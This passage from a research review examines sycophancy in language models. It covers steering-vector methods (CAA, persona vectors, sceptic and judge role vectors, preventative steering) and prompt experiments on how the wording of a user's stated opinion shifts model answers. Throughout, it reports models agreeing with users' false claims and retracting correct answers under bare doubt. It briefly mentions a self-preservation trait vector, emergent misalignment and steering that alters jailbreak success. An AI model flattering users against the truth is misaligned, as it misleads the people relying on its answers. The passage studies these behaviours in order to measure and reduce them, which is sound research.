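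The CAA vector doesn't favour any particular answer, because the agreeable answers to hundreds of questions have little content in common. It's unclear whether it selects a frame. In the experiments with cups, the routers act at the last token of the question, before the model answers. CAA takes its activations one step later, at an answer the researchers have supplied, so it may capture features of an agreeable answer rather than what causes the model to agree.

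The first results, on Llama 2 Chat, were weak for sycophancy and are now mainly of historical interest. On the 13-billion-parameter model, subtracting the vector lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56. Adding the vector should have raised it, but lowered it to 0.60. Subtracting the vector also lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 0.63 to 0.58 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge that Panickssery and colleagues reduced to two options per question. Guessing scores 0.5 on this version, so the model lost more than a third of its margin over guessing, though the researchers considered the effect minor.

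An earlier post from 2023, *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, had already raised the idea of perspectives, suggesting that a model might store one set of facts along with how various people's opinions differ from them. In support, it reported that subtracting a vector built from opinion questions made the base version of Llama 2 7B more accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. One commenter proposed a simpler explanation, that the vector changes how much the model uses the earlier text, which includes the user's self-description. The author doubted this because the vector was associated with words like "agree" and opposed to words like "truth". Those associations are at least as consistent with a trait as with a change of perspective.

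More recently, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, built CAA vectors with balanced letters for three small open models. They tested the vectors on 20 open-ended prompts from users with plausible but mistaken beliefs, and a judge model scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100:

| Model | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 16.8 | 23.0 | 49.5 |
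| OLMo 3 7B | 16.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16.2 | 21.5 | 41.8 |

The replies stayed coherent, with average coherence scores of about 89 to 94 out of 100. Only OLMo's 11-point reduction in sycophancy is clearly larger than the noise, with a standard error of 3.2. The other two reductions are about one and a half standard errors. On SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, the vector increased sycophancy much more effectively than it reduced it, perhaps because these models' sycophancy scores were fairly low to begin with.

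### Losing agreement with true statements

All 20 of those users were mistaken, so the test couldn't show whether the vector also suppresses agreement with users who are right. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, checked this on Llama 3 8B by having the user take both sides of each topic in separate conversations. A model is being sycophantic if it agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats, but not if it agrees that the Earth is round and doesn't agree that it is flat.

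Buchan computed the vector by subtracting the average activation before agreement from the average before disagreement, without CAA's matched pairs. On topics where the model had endorsed both sides, steering cut agreement from 93 percent to about 10 percent. It also cut agreement with established facts by 20 percent, such as that the Earth is round or that vaccines don't cause autism. Testing only false claims would not have revealed this drop, because the model rejected nearly all of them before steering.

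The vector therefore suppresses agreement in general, although it suppresses sycophantic agreement much more. Buchan found that the two kinds of agreement occupy different regions of activation space, but that the vector overlaps with both about equally. The activations contain information that a more selective intervention could use, but the difference of means doesn't capture it, much as it failed to switch frames in the sentences about paintings.

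The damage also depended on the prompt. The original prompt asked the model to act like a friend in a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt, the unsteered model endorsed the sycophantic topics only 5 percent of the time, but the same vector at half the strength still reduced its agreement with true statements from 100 to 70 percent. A vector that is always on will often steer conversations like these, where it can reduce correct agreement even though there is almost no sycophancy to remove.

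Buchan's study is a case study of one small model. On Mistral 7B, the vector barely reduced sycophancy, so Buchan couldn't test its side effects there. Buchan also cites research in which vectors for apparently harmless traits, including sycophancy, changed how often jailbreaks succeeded. The size of the change depended on how much the vector overlapped with the direction for refusing requests.

### Persona vectors

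CAA needs a suitable set of labelled questions for each trait. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated this work in a paper called *Persona Vectors*. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, and *Survive at All Costs* (2026) describe the procedure, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Describe a trait, such as sycophancy.
2. Have a language model write five pairs of system prompts, in which one prompt encourages the trait and the other suppresses it. Have it also write 20 questions likely to bring out the trait, and instructions for grading the answers.
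3. Collect answers to every question under every prompt, which gives 200 answers.
4. Have a judge model score each answer for the trait from 0 to 100, and discard any answer that was meant to show the trait but scored 50 or less.
5. Average the activations over all the tokens in each set of answers, and subtract.

Because the procedure starts from a description, it is easy to apply to new traits. *Survive at All Costs*, for example, used it for self-preservation. But *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found traits for which the standard procedure couldn't extract a direction, although a vector taken from a related fine-tuned model sometimes worked instead.

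A persona vector comes from whole replies rather than the single letters used for a CAA vector, so it can capture flattery and enthusiasm that a choice between A and B would never show. But it is still a trait vector and doesn't represent a separate character with its own opinions.

The same vector can serve as a probe for monitoring the trait. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), persona vectors could predict the changes in personality that a model would undergo when fine-tuned on narrow data. Yang and colleagues did something similar with their CAA vectors, which they used to score training data:

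s(x) = (ā(x) − μ) · v

Here ā(x) is the average activation over a training example, μ is the average over all the scored data, and v has length one.

The datasets with the highest scores tended to be about personas. They contained named people and words like "pleased", "glad" and "fun", while the lowest-scoring datasets were drier and more factual. The scores may measure exposure to sycophancy, as Yang and colleagues take them to, but a vector that measured only warmth would probably produce much the same ranking.

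*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* re-extracted trait vectors while the model played various characters and found that the same trait was represented differently under each one. The differences affected both steering and probes. A sycophancy monitor built on the default assistant may therefore also become less reliable as the model drifts away from that character, which is when developers would most want to use it.

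Izawa and colleagues studied the side effects of steering with persona vectors on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tested six traits, including sycophancy, evil and humour. Adding a vector soon made the text incoherent. Subtracting one did less damage, although coherence still fell when they pushed too far. MMLU scores changed by at most half a percent for every vector except hallucination, even at strengths that made the text incoherent. Scores on a test of instruction following fell too late to serve as a warning. Lu and colleagues relied partly on benchmarks of these kinds to argue that activation capping does little harm, so their evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks.

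### Preventative steering

Developers can also use a persona vector during training. If useful fine-tuning data would also make a model more sycophantic, they can use **preventative steering**, which adds the sycophancy vector to the residual stream throughout fine-tuning and removes it before release. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) used this method as a baseline, adding the vector at every token, and found that a strength of 5 worked better than 1.

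Adding the vector for an unwanted trait during training can reduce how much of that trait the model learns. Training changes a model's weights to fit the data, and if the vector already supplies the trait, the weights need to change less.

Suppose training on the data pushes a model toward a sycophancy level of 5, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights by 4, so the released model is at 5. If the developers use a vector to add 4 during training and remove it before release, the weights can stay as they are and the released model is at 1. If they use the vector to subtract 4 during training instead, the weights must change by 8 to reach 5, and the released model is at 9 once the vector is removed.

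Something like the last case seems to have happened when Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction while training it on data that cause misalignment (*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 2026). Broad misalignment rose from 24 to 51 percent, whereas a random vector of the same length lowered it. They also attribute the rise to the weights compensating for the subtraction. They ran each condition only once, so the exact figures may not mean much.

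Preventative steering leaves no vector in the released model that could suppress a correct answer. Any side effects must come through the weights, which makes them harder to trace to the vector used in training.

### Steering fewer components

Izawa and colleagues attribute the loss of coherence to steering the residual stream, which carries information about everything the model is doing. In each of their two main models, they traced the persona vectors to three attention heads in a single layer. Steering only those heads gave the best trade-off between the trait and coherence in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. These included both comparisons that aimed to suppress sycophancy.

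The same three heads mattered for all six traits, so they probably control style in general. Disabling them in Qwen greatly weakened the traits but left coherence and MMLU scores almost unchanged. This suggests a way to reduce flattery, but it may not help with the question about water, because a model can agree with a false claim in any style.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied changes of answer instead. The user responds to a correct answer with something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model may retract it. They trained probes to detect these retractions and used the probes' weights as steering directions. On Gemma 3 4B, a probe on the residual stream reached 99.6 percent accuracy, but steering there helped only a little. A few heads in the middle layers worked better, and those heads paid particular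 attention to the user's expression of doubt:

| Method | Gemma: first answer correct | Gemma: correct after doubt | Llama: first answer correct | Llama: correct after doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 52.4% | 42.6% | 51.8% | 37.2% |
| Prompt to stay truthful | 62.8% | 48.1% | 58.5% | 48.2% |
| Random directions in heads | 50.0% | 42.7% | 54.2% | 39.0% |
| Probe directions in heads | 54.8% | 53.6% | 51.2% | 49.3% |

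Steering the heads reduced the share of correct answers that Gemma retracted from 40.7 to 34.4 percent, and the share that Llama 3.2 3B retracted from 51.7 to 25.0 percent.

Together, these retraction rates and the table give a rough idea of whether the models could still correct their own mistakes. On Gemma, the share of questions that went from a wrong answer to a right one rose from about 11 to 18 percent. On Llama, it fell slightly, from about 12 to 11 percent. If all the figures come from the same runs, the steering did not simply make the models keep their first answers. But the user expressed doubt without giving evidence, so we can infer little about how the models update when they have good reason to.

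The prompt did nearly as well as steering on Llama after the doubt, and it also improved the first answers on both models. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, also found a prompt hard to beat. They had a model rewrite its replies in steps, from strongly resisting the user to strongly sycophantic, then used a sparse autoencoder to find features that grew steadily stronger or weaker across the steps. On 50 scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B, setting such features to zero and using the best prompt each gave a sycophancy score of 0.33, compared with 0.43 for a persona vector (lower is better).

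The graded features look better than the persona vector, but their score of 0.33 was the best from ten variants of the method, and the others scored as high as 0.48. The comparison also lacks a score for the model without any intervention, so it doesn't show how much the persona vector helped.

### Sceptics, judges and devil's advocates

Kelkar and colleagues asked whether a developer could use existing role vectors instead of sycophancy data. From the set that Lu and colleagues had released, they took vectors for critical roles (Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate) and agreeable roles (Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator). They subtracted the default assistant's average activation from each vector and scaled the results to length one. For comparison, they built a CAA vector from about 2,000 pairs of answers to questions about politics and language-processing research.

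The vectors were tested on Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B with 300 philosophy questions. In each question, the user states a view and asks the model to choose between two options. Each question appeared with the options in both orders, because Gemma picked option A 93 percent of the time. Half of the questions were used to choose the steering strengths, and the other half to test them.

Their main measure is the **sycophancy logit**:

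logit = log P(answer matching the user) − log P(other answer)

A logit of zero means the two answers are equally likely. Without steering, Gemma's average logit was 1.01, or odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the user's answer. Steering toward Skeptic lowered it by 0.71, to 0.30, or odds of 1.35 to 1. On a question with these average odds, the chance of Gemma agreeing with the user would fall from 73 to 57 percent, assuming it gave one of the two answers. Qwen started at 3.00, or about 20 to 1, and Skeptic lowered it by 1.82, to 1.18, or about 3.3 to 1.

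| Vector | Gemma: change in logit | Gemma: change in agreement | Qwen: change in logit | Qwen: change in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | −0.88 | −8.9 points | −1.97 | −20.9 points |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 points | −1.82 | −18.1 points |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 points | −2.27 | −16.6 points |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 points | −1.70 | −4.4 points |
| Random, same strength as the roles | −0.15 | +3.0 points | −0.76 | −1.6 points |

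On average, the vectors for the three critical roles achieved 68 percent of CAA's reduction in the logit on Gemma and 98 percent on Qwen, even though nobody designed these vectors to reduce sycophancy.

Counting answers instead changes the comparison. The critical roles then achieve about 103 percent of CAA's reduction on Gemma and 62 percent on Qwen, so the model on which they look better depends on the measure. The two measures can differ because an answer changes only when the logit crosses zero. The judge role lowered Qwen's logit a lot, but usually not enough to change the answer from the user's.

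The counts for Gemma are also hard to interpret. The model agreed with the user 59.7 percent of the time before steering and about 50 percent afterwards. A model that ignored the user's opinion would score about 50 percent, but so would one that always answered A, and Gemma was already close to doing that. The logit isn't a complete safeguard, because it compares only the two answer tokens, and Kelkar and colleagues didn't measure how much probability the model gave to other tokens. Yang and colleagues did, and rejected any setting in which the two valid answers lost more than half of their original probability.

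### How much of the effect comes from the role

Random vectors also reduced the logit, and on Qwen their effects varied widely, averaging −0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.91 across ten vectors. Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate were 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations below that average, so one or two random vectors could plausibly have done as well. CAA was no easier to distinguish from random vectors at its own setting. On Gemma, the critical roles were about 2.5 to 3.7 standard deviations below the random average. The evidence that the vector's direction matters therefore comes mostly from Gemma, where the roles' effect on the logit was a smaller share of CAA's than on Qwen.

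Steering in many other directions also lowered Qwen's logit. The largest reduction, 2.41, came from steering along the Assistant Axis with a positive coefficient, which by Lu and colleagues' definition means toward the default assistant. The role vectors point away from the default assistant, toward some other character. It is hard to see how both could be the right change of frame. Perhaps Qwen's 20-to-1 preference for the user's answer is easy to disturb, and most disturbances bring the odds closer to even.

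The directions of role vectors can be found without sycophancy data, but Kelkar and colleagues chose each vector's strength, and whether to add or subtract it, by its effect on sycophancy in the tuning questions. For two further critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, adding the vector worked best on Gemma and subtracting it worked best on Qwen. A developer who relied on the role's name to make this choice would have added the Contrarian vector on both models.

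Kelkar and colleagues left these two roles out of their averages. Including them would lower the critical roles' average effect on Gemma from 68 to 59 percent of CAA's. Lu and colleagues' set is large, so a developer has many chances to pick a role that sounds suitable but isn't.

The agreeable roles did not produce the opposite effect. On Gemma, they changed the logit by only −0.05 to +0.10. This could mean that the default assistant is already about as agreeable as a peacekeeper, although Gemma had plenty of room to agree more often. Qwen had less room, and steering it strongly toward Pacifist made it repeat itself. The character types also don't match well with how similar the role vectors are. On Gemma, the vector for Judge is closer to the one for Peacekeeper than to those for Skeptic and Devil's Advocate, yet Judge reduced sycophancy and Peacekeeper hardly affected it.

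### Nearly perpendicular vectors

The role vectors are nearly perpendicular to the CAA vector, with cosine similarities below 0.17 in magnitude on both models, so they aren't weaker copies of it. On Qwen, the cosine for Skeptic is −0.10, so steering toward Skeptic at a strength of 200 moves the activation only 20 units along the CAA direction, compared with 200 for CAA itself. The earlier version of the paper took the low similarities as a sign that sycophancy is better understood as a property of the persona than as a single direction.

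Perpendicular vectors can have the same effect through the same mechanism. Suppose a later layer measures how inclined the model is to agree by adding the first two numbers of the activation. One vector lowers the first number by 1, and another lowers the second number by 1. The vectors are perpendicular, but each lowers the sum by 1, so both have the same effect on everything after that layer. The later version of the paper acknowledges that the angles don't establish separate mechanisms, and that even a small component along the CAA direction could have a large effect.

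A more direct test of the frame account would compare the steered answers with the answers the model gives when the user states no opinion. If the Skeptic vector makes the model answer from its own view, the two sets of answers should match. If the vector makes the model more inclined to disagree, the model should contradict even users who share its view. Kelkar and colleagues don't make this comparison.

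One of their examples suggests that the vector may change the manner of Gemma's response more than the answer. A user playing John Locke argues for empiricism, the view that knowledge comes from experience. Gemma normally tells Locke it is an honour to meet him, then agrees. With the Skeptic vector, it respectfully disagrees and raises the problem of induction. But when it has to choose between the two options, it chooses the same one with and without steering.

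### The claim about accuracy

The original abstract of *Playing Devil's Advocate*, which is still on the ICML website, claimed that steering toward doubtful or critical characters, "unlike CAA, maintains accuracy when the user is correct". This claim was the strongest reason to think that role vectors are cleaner than trait vectors, and it describes the advantage that a change of frame should have over trait steering.

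The claim rested on 16 questions put to Qwen, half of them about true statements, such as 2 + 2 = 4, and half about false ones, such as water being an element. A program graded the replies by looking for keywords. For the later version, Kelkar and colleagues had OpenAI's Astra model read the saved replies and check whether each one contained the right answer:

| Vector | Correct by keywords | Correct on rereading |
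|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| CAA | 9 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Skeptic | 13 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Judge | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Devil's Advocate | 12 of 16 | 13 of 16, with 3 unclear |

The keyword program wrongly marked the CAA-steered model as hedging when the model plainly agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, and it counted some correct answers about chemistry as refusals because they included the words "As an AI". CAA's apparent disadvantage disappears when the replies are reread. Devil's Advocate is the only critical or targeted vector with a problem, because its replies about the Second World War, water and falling objects didn't settle the question.

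The rereading has its own weaknesses. Astra was the only grader and knew which vector had produced each reply, and about two thirds of the saved replies had been cut off at 500 characters. These problems limit how much we can conclude from the new scores, but they aren't evidence for the original claim.

The new scores don't show that CAA is harmless either. The model without steering also got every answer right, including on the false statements, so there was no sycophancy for steering to reduce. The questions were probably also too easy to reveal a moderate loss of correct agreement. Buchan's vector left agreement with established facts above 70 percent at every usable strength, and 8 true statements are too few to detect a small loss reliably.

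Kelkar and colleagues' results therefore support only the narrower conclusion that some existing role vectors, once tuned for strength, can reduce agreement on philosophy questions about as much as CAA can, at least on Gemma. There is no good evidence yet that they do so with fewer side effects. The researchers didn't measure general abilities, include a persona vector for sycophancy, or check whether steering away from the default assistant weakens refusals, as it did in Yoo and colleagues' experiments.

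Buchan's method would be a good way to compare Skeptic and CAA. Researchers could adjust both until they reduce sycophantic agreement by the same amount, then measure how much agreement with true statements each one removes. The statements would need to be less obvious than 2 + 2 = 4, and the test would need neutral prompts as well as friendly ones, since Buchan's vector did the most damage on neutral prompts.

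## Prompt experiments: how much it matters whose opinion is stated

The prompts "I believe the answer is B" and "They believe the answer is B" state the same claim but attribute it to different people. If a model's answer depends on this difference, users and developers might be able to change the perspective it answers from by rewording a question, without access to its activations. Prompt experiments can also cover far more models and questions than steering experiments. Their main weakness is that rewording a prompt changes several things besides whose opinion is stated.

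### "I believe" and "they believe"

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave four-option questions from MMLU to seven models with about 7 billion parameters each. Before each question, the user said something like "I believe the right answer is B", and the user's answer was always wrong. The models chose it 63.7 percent of the time on average, ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 percent. A model guessing at random would choose the user's wrong answer 25 percent of the time, so some of this isn't sycophancy.

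They then described the person who held the opinion as a beginner, an intermediate or an expert, and wrote each description in both the first and the third person. For example, "As a novice in high-school statistics, I have just started exploring this topic" became "A novice in high-school statistics has just started exploring this topic". The models agreed with the wrong answer at these rates:

| Model | Beginner, "I" | Beginner, "they" | Expert, "I" | Expert, "they" |
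|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.0% | 23.5% | 39.5% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 23.9% | 45.8% | 35.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.6% | 39.5% | 61.9% | 45.5% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 77.9% | 51.4% | 77.8% | 60.6% |
| OPT 6.7B | 65.0% | 43.1% | 64.3% | 42.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51.3% | 45.8% | 58.5% | 47.9% |
| Falcon 7B | 91.2% | 77.0% | 88.1% | 70.6% |

Every model agreed less when the opinion was stated in the third person. Wang and colleagues report an average reduction of 13.6 percentage points, but the reductions in their detailed results average about 16.

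Less agreement didn't always mean more correct answers. When the prompt referred to the expert as "they" instead of "I", OPT's agreement fell by about 22 points, but its accuracy only rose from 12 to 19 percent. It mostly replaced the user's wrong answer with a different wrong answer. A change of frame would produce this result in a model whose own view is usually wrong, but the same would happen if the opinion had less influence on its answers.

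Wang and colleagues conclude that models don't respond to expertise because they don't represent it. This seems roughly right for the user's own expertise, which changed agreement by less than 5 points in six of the models and by 7 in Pythia. But when the opinion was attributed to a third person, Qwen and Llama agreed with experts about 11 points more often than with beginners. So these two models may treat a third person's opinion partly as testimony, whose weight depends on the source, while following the user's opinion for some other reason. Experiments that vary a source's reliability directly test this better.

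### Where the user's answer takes over

To find out when the opinion takes effect, Wang and colleagues used the **logit lens**, which applies the model's final output step to the activation at an earlier layer. This gives a rough idea of what the model would answer if it stopped there. They scored each option x by how far its raw output score, or logit, lay between the lowest and highest of the four:

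DS(x) = (l_x − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

They also added a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. If the logits for A, B, C and D are 2, 5, 1 and 3, B scores 1, A scores 0.25 and C scores 0.

In Llama 3.1 8B, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead in layers 1 to 10. Between about layers 16 and 19, the user's answer moved ahead if the user had given an opinion; otherwise the correct answer did. The turning point was around layer 19 in Llama and layer 22 in Qwen.

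The correct answer never gained a strong lead for the opinion to reverse, though the paper describes this result as the opinion overriding learned knowledge. The model might not have retrieved the answer, or it might have held the answer in a form that the logit lens doesn't detect, much as a model can hold the cup's real colour while it answers about Anna's belief. Only the second possibility fits the model choosing the wrong frame, and the logit lens can't distinguish the two.

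First-person and third-person prompts had similar effects on Llama until about layer 24. After that, the first-person prompts moved the model's predictions further from those it made when the prompt stated no opinion. Part of this late growth probably comes from the method, since the logit lens gives vague predictions at early layers and sharper ones later.

Wang and colleagues also swapped activations between runs. When they copied the activation from a run without a stated opinion into a run with one, Llama's agreement fell by 36 percent, and the reverse swap induced agreement. But they made the swap at layer 32, Llama's last layer, where the activation already contains the answer. In the lookback study by Prakash and colleagues, late swaps also just carried over the word from the donor run, the one the activation came from. A swap near layer 19 would be more informative, particularly if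 the users in the two runs favoured different letters. The answer would then change to the receiving user's letter if the swap moved the frame, and to the donor user's letter if it moved the content.

### Twenty-one ways to state an opinion

The largest comparison of wordings is from October 2026. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 open models on 42,608 factual questions with short, definite answers. They asked each question without an opinion, with a correct opinion and with an incorrect one, and worded the opinions in 21 ways:

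| What the wording varied | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared belief | "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" | Largest effect; accuracy fell by 29 points when X was wrong |
| Source | "An expert in this area said the answer is X" | Second-largest effect; accuracy fell by 16 points |
| Confidence | "I am not very sure that the answer is X" | Smallest effect, whether X was right or wrong |
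| User's expertise, authority or social pressure | "I am an expert in this area. I think the answer is X" | At most 2 points between wordings |
| Stakes or consequences | "Your response will be used for a very important project" | At most 4 points between wordings |

The result for "we" is less alarming than it looks. "What do we think the answer is?" is a question about a belief the user has just stated, so X is arguably the right answer even when it is false. This would also explain why the wording still had an effect on easy questions, where most others had little. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that it may have changed the task into continuing a scenario. Another of their wordings, in which the user begins with "We think" but asks what "you" think, is a fairer test of shared belief.

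Attributing an opinion to a third person instead of the user doesn't always weaken its effect. Opinions attributed to an unnamed expert influenced the models more than those stated in any first-person singular wording. As in the results for Qwen and Llama above, expertise mattered when it belonged to someone other than the user. Correct opinions had less effect when attributed to ChatGPT than when attributed to human or written sources, and wrong opinions attributed to ChatGPT had a relatively small effect.

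The models were more likely to follow a correct opinion than an incorrect one. Averaged over topics, an incorrect opinion made them abandon a correct answer 20 percent of the time, while a correct opinion made them fix a wrong answer 53 percent of the time. They were also easier to mislead on hard questions. In geography, they abandoned 43 percent of their correct answers on the hardest questions and 11 percent on the easiest. Relying more on other people when unsure is reasonable, so some of what Seo and colleagues count as sycophancy may be sensible updating. A few of the "incorrect" opinions were also arguably correct. For example, on a question about what sort of creature a water moccasin is, the suggested answer could be a broader or narrower category than the expected one.

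The "we" wording produced the most errors and also the most corrections, and the unsure wording produced the fewest of both. Rewording therefore didn't reduce harmful influence without also reducing helpful influence. Larger models did somewhat better, resisting incorrect opinions more and, in most model families, also accepting more corrections.

### Asking the model to take another standpoint

A developer can change who the model answers as, instead of whose opinion the prompt states. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) told models to reason as a person called Andrew. They took the idea from research on people who calm themselves by thinking about their situation in the third person.

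In the main test, the model had to defend an assigned position in a debate while the user disagreed four times in the same words, without giving counterarguments. The score was the average number of turns, out of five, before the model gave up its position. The Andrew prompt raised the score from 0.83 to 4.02 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 2.44 to 4.56 for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's headline figure, a reduction in sycophancy of "up to 63.8%", is Qwen's gain of 3.19 turns divided by five. Stronger models had little room to improve. GPT-4o went from 4.67 to 4.83, and o3-mini stayed at about 4.95.

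This test measures how long a model keeps to an assigned position, so it is closer to a test of role-play drift than of factual sycophancy. The Andrew prompt didn't help consistently when the user's question contained a false assumption that the model should have corrected. On those questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 2.92 to 3.43 turns, Llama 3.3 70B got worse, from 1.90 to 1.73, and several models hardly changed. When the user relied on a stereotype, an explicit instruction not to be sycophantic generally helped more than the Andrew prompt.

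Hong and colleagues also asked the models directly whether the false assumptions they had accepted were true. Each model classified between 51 and 75 percent of them correctly. The higher figures suggest that the models often had the right answer available but didn't use it, as the frame account requires. The lower figures are about what guessing between true and false would produce.

A more direct approach is to tell the model to answer as it would have without the user's opinion. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that such instructions don't reliably work. Their clearest figures come from yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each answer with the one the same model gave when the text didn't mention race or gender, and measured the average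 distance in log-odds:

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions reduced some of the differences between groups, but they moved the answers further from those the models gave when they really didn't have the information. Christian and Mazor report that similar instructions also failed to overcome sycophancy. This is a serious problem for any prompt that says "answer from your own view", because the model may be unable to work out what that view would have been. But the counterfactual reasoning that Bhalla and Gligorić asked for worked on most models, so such prompts don't always fail.

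Letting the model send the question, without the biasing information, to a fresh copy of itself worked much better. The copy never sees the user's opinion, so its answer can't depend on it. The original model usually followed the copy's answer, but sometimes overrode it in the user's favour. For sycophancy, this method comes close to the definition of the model's own view, but it could easily fail the test of warranted updating. It passes only if, when the user gives a good reason along with an opinion, the copy receives the reason without the opinion.

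### Agreeable characters

A character's personality also affects how often it agrees with users. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 small open models 275 personas, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model filled in a personality questionnaire about each persona to score its agreeableness. The model then played the persona while answering 4,950 prompts in 33 topic categories. In each prompt, a user stated an opinion and asked for agreement.

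In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable personas agreed with users more often. The correlation was 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.85 in OLMo 3 7B. Among the other four models, Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with everything, and in GPT-OSS 20B the more agreeable personas agreed less often, with a correlation of −0.48.

Giving a model a persona usually made it agree less than it did as a generic assistant, even though many of the personas were agreeable. Llama's agreement score fell from 0.36 to an average of 0.05, and 99 percent of its personas scored clearly below the default. This fits the weak effect of the agreeable role vectors that Kelkar and colleagues tested on Gemma 2. But Gemma 3 1B's score rose from 0.37 to 0.59.

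These were matters of opinion, so Shah and colleagues couldn't score the replies for accuracy. They also classified agreement by keywords and patterns, which may miss agreement that a character phrases unusually. The results show that the choice of character matters, but they don't show whether a disagreeable character would still agree with a fact, such as that iron is an element.

### When the model knows more about the user

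Real users often reveal their opinions over many conversations without stating them in the question. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students, an average of 90 queries each. They then gave this material to models as context for new questions.

One set of questions asked for personal advice about scenarios from a Reddit forum, where members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest any wrongdoing. Adding a short memory profile of the user and an instruction to personalise raised the rate of sycophantic replies by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. For GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, neither the profile nor the full conversations made a significant difference.

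The other set asked the model to explain a policy on a political topic, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Here, context alone made no significant difference. The explanations moved toward a student's outlook only when the model could infer that outlook accurately, and then by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

The contrast is useful because a model can't answer from the user's frame unless it represents what the user believes. The political explanations meet this condition, but it's less clear that the advice does, since unrelated conversations that revealed nothing about the user also raised the rate of uncritical replies, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini. Long context may therefore increase approval for reasons largely unrelated to the user's opinions. But Jain and colleagues tested the political questions on only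 two models, and some of the shift may be personalisation that the students would have wanted.

### Correcting a belief instead of reporting it

Models also make the opposite mistake. A user might write, "I believe that water is an element. Do I believe that water is an element?" The correct answer is yes, but models often answer no, apparently because water is a compound. A general tendency to agree can't explain this, since "yes" would also be the agreeable answer.

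*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark that tests how models handle belief, knowledge and fact. Models correctly confirmed that a person held a false belief 54.4 percent of the time when that person was the user and 80.7 percent of the time when it was a third person. The journal version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. GPT-4o's accuracy at confirming that the user held a belief fell from 98.2 percent when the belief was true to 64.4 percent when it was false. DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90 percent to 14.4 percent.

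Newer open models still make this mistake, but how often depends on the wording. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave the first-person questions to ten Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 models, using 18 expressions of belief. With "I believe", average accuracy was 28 points lower for false claims than for true ones. The gap was 49 points for "I am certain" and 50 for "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points lower for true claims than for false ones. The gap for "I vaguely remember" may partly reflect the meaning of "remember", since people don't usually say that someone remembers something that never happened.

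Nguyen and Salim think that the models confuse one task with another, checking whether the claim is true instead of whether the user believes it. When the models' written reasoning checked the facts, they confirmed only 25 percent of false beliefs, compared with 76 percent otherwise. To test whether this was a cause, the researchers added an instruction about fact-checking. For four common expressions, including "believe" and "think", average accuracy on false claims was:

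| Instruction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fact-checking required | 37.2% |
| No instruction | 48.3% |
| Fact-checking allowed | 56.8% |
| Fact-checking forbidden | 80.7% |

A single sentence therefore recovered much of the lost accuracy, so the models must usually have represented the user's belief without reporting it. This is some of the best evidence from prompting that models can choose the wrong frame, though it concerns the opposite of sycophancy. A developer couldn't safely leave the instruction on, because it might also stop the model from correcting users when it should.

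Changing the models' internal attention was less successful. When Nguyen and Salim reduced the attention from the answer to the claim, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59 to 71 percent. Its accuracy at identifying the same kind of claims as false fell only from 83 to 80 percent, so the change was fairly selective. The effects in the other nine models were smaller, mixed or absent.

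### What else changes with the wording

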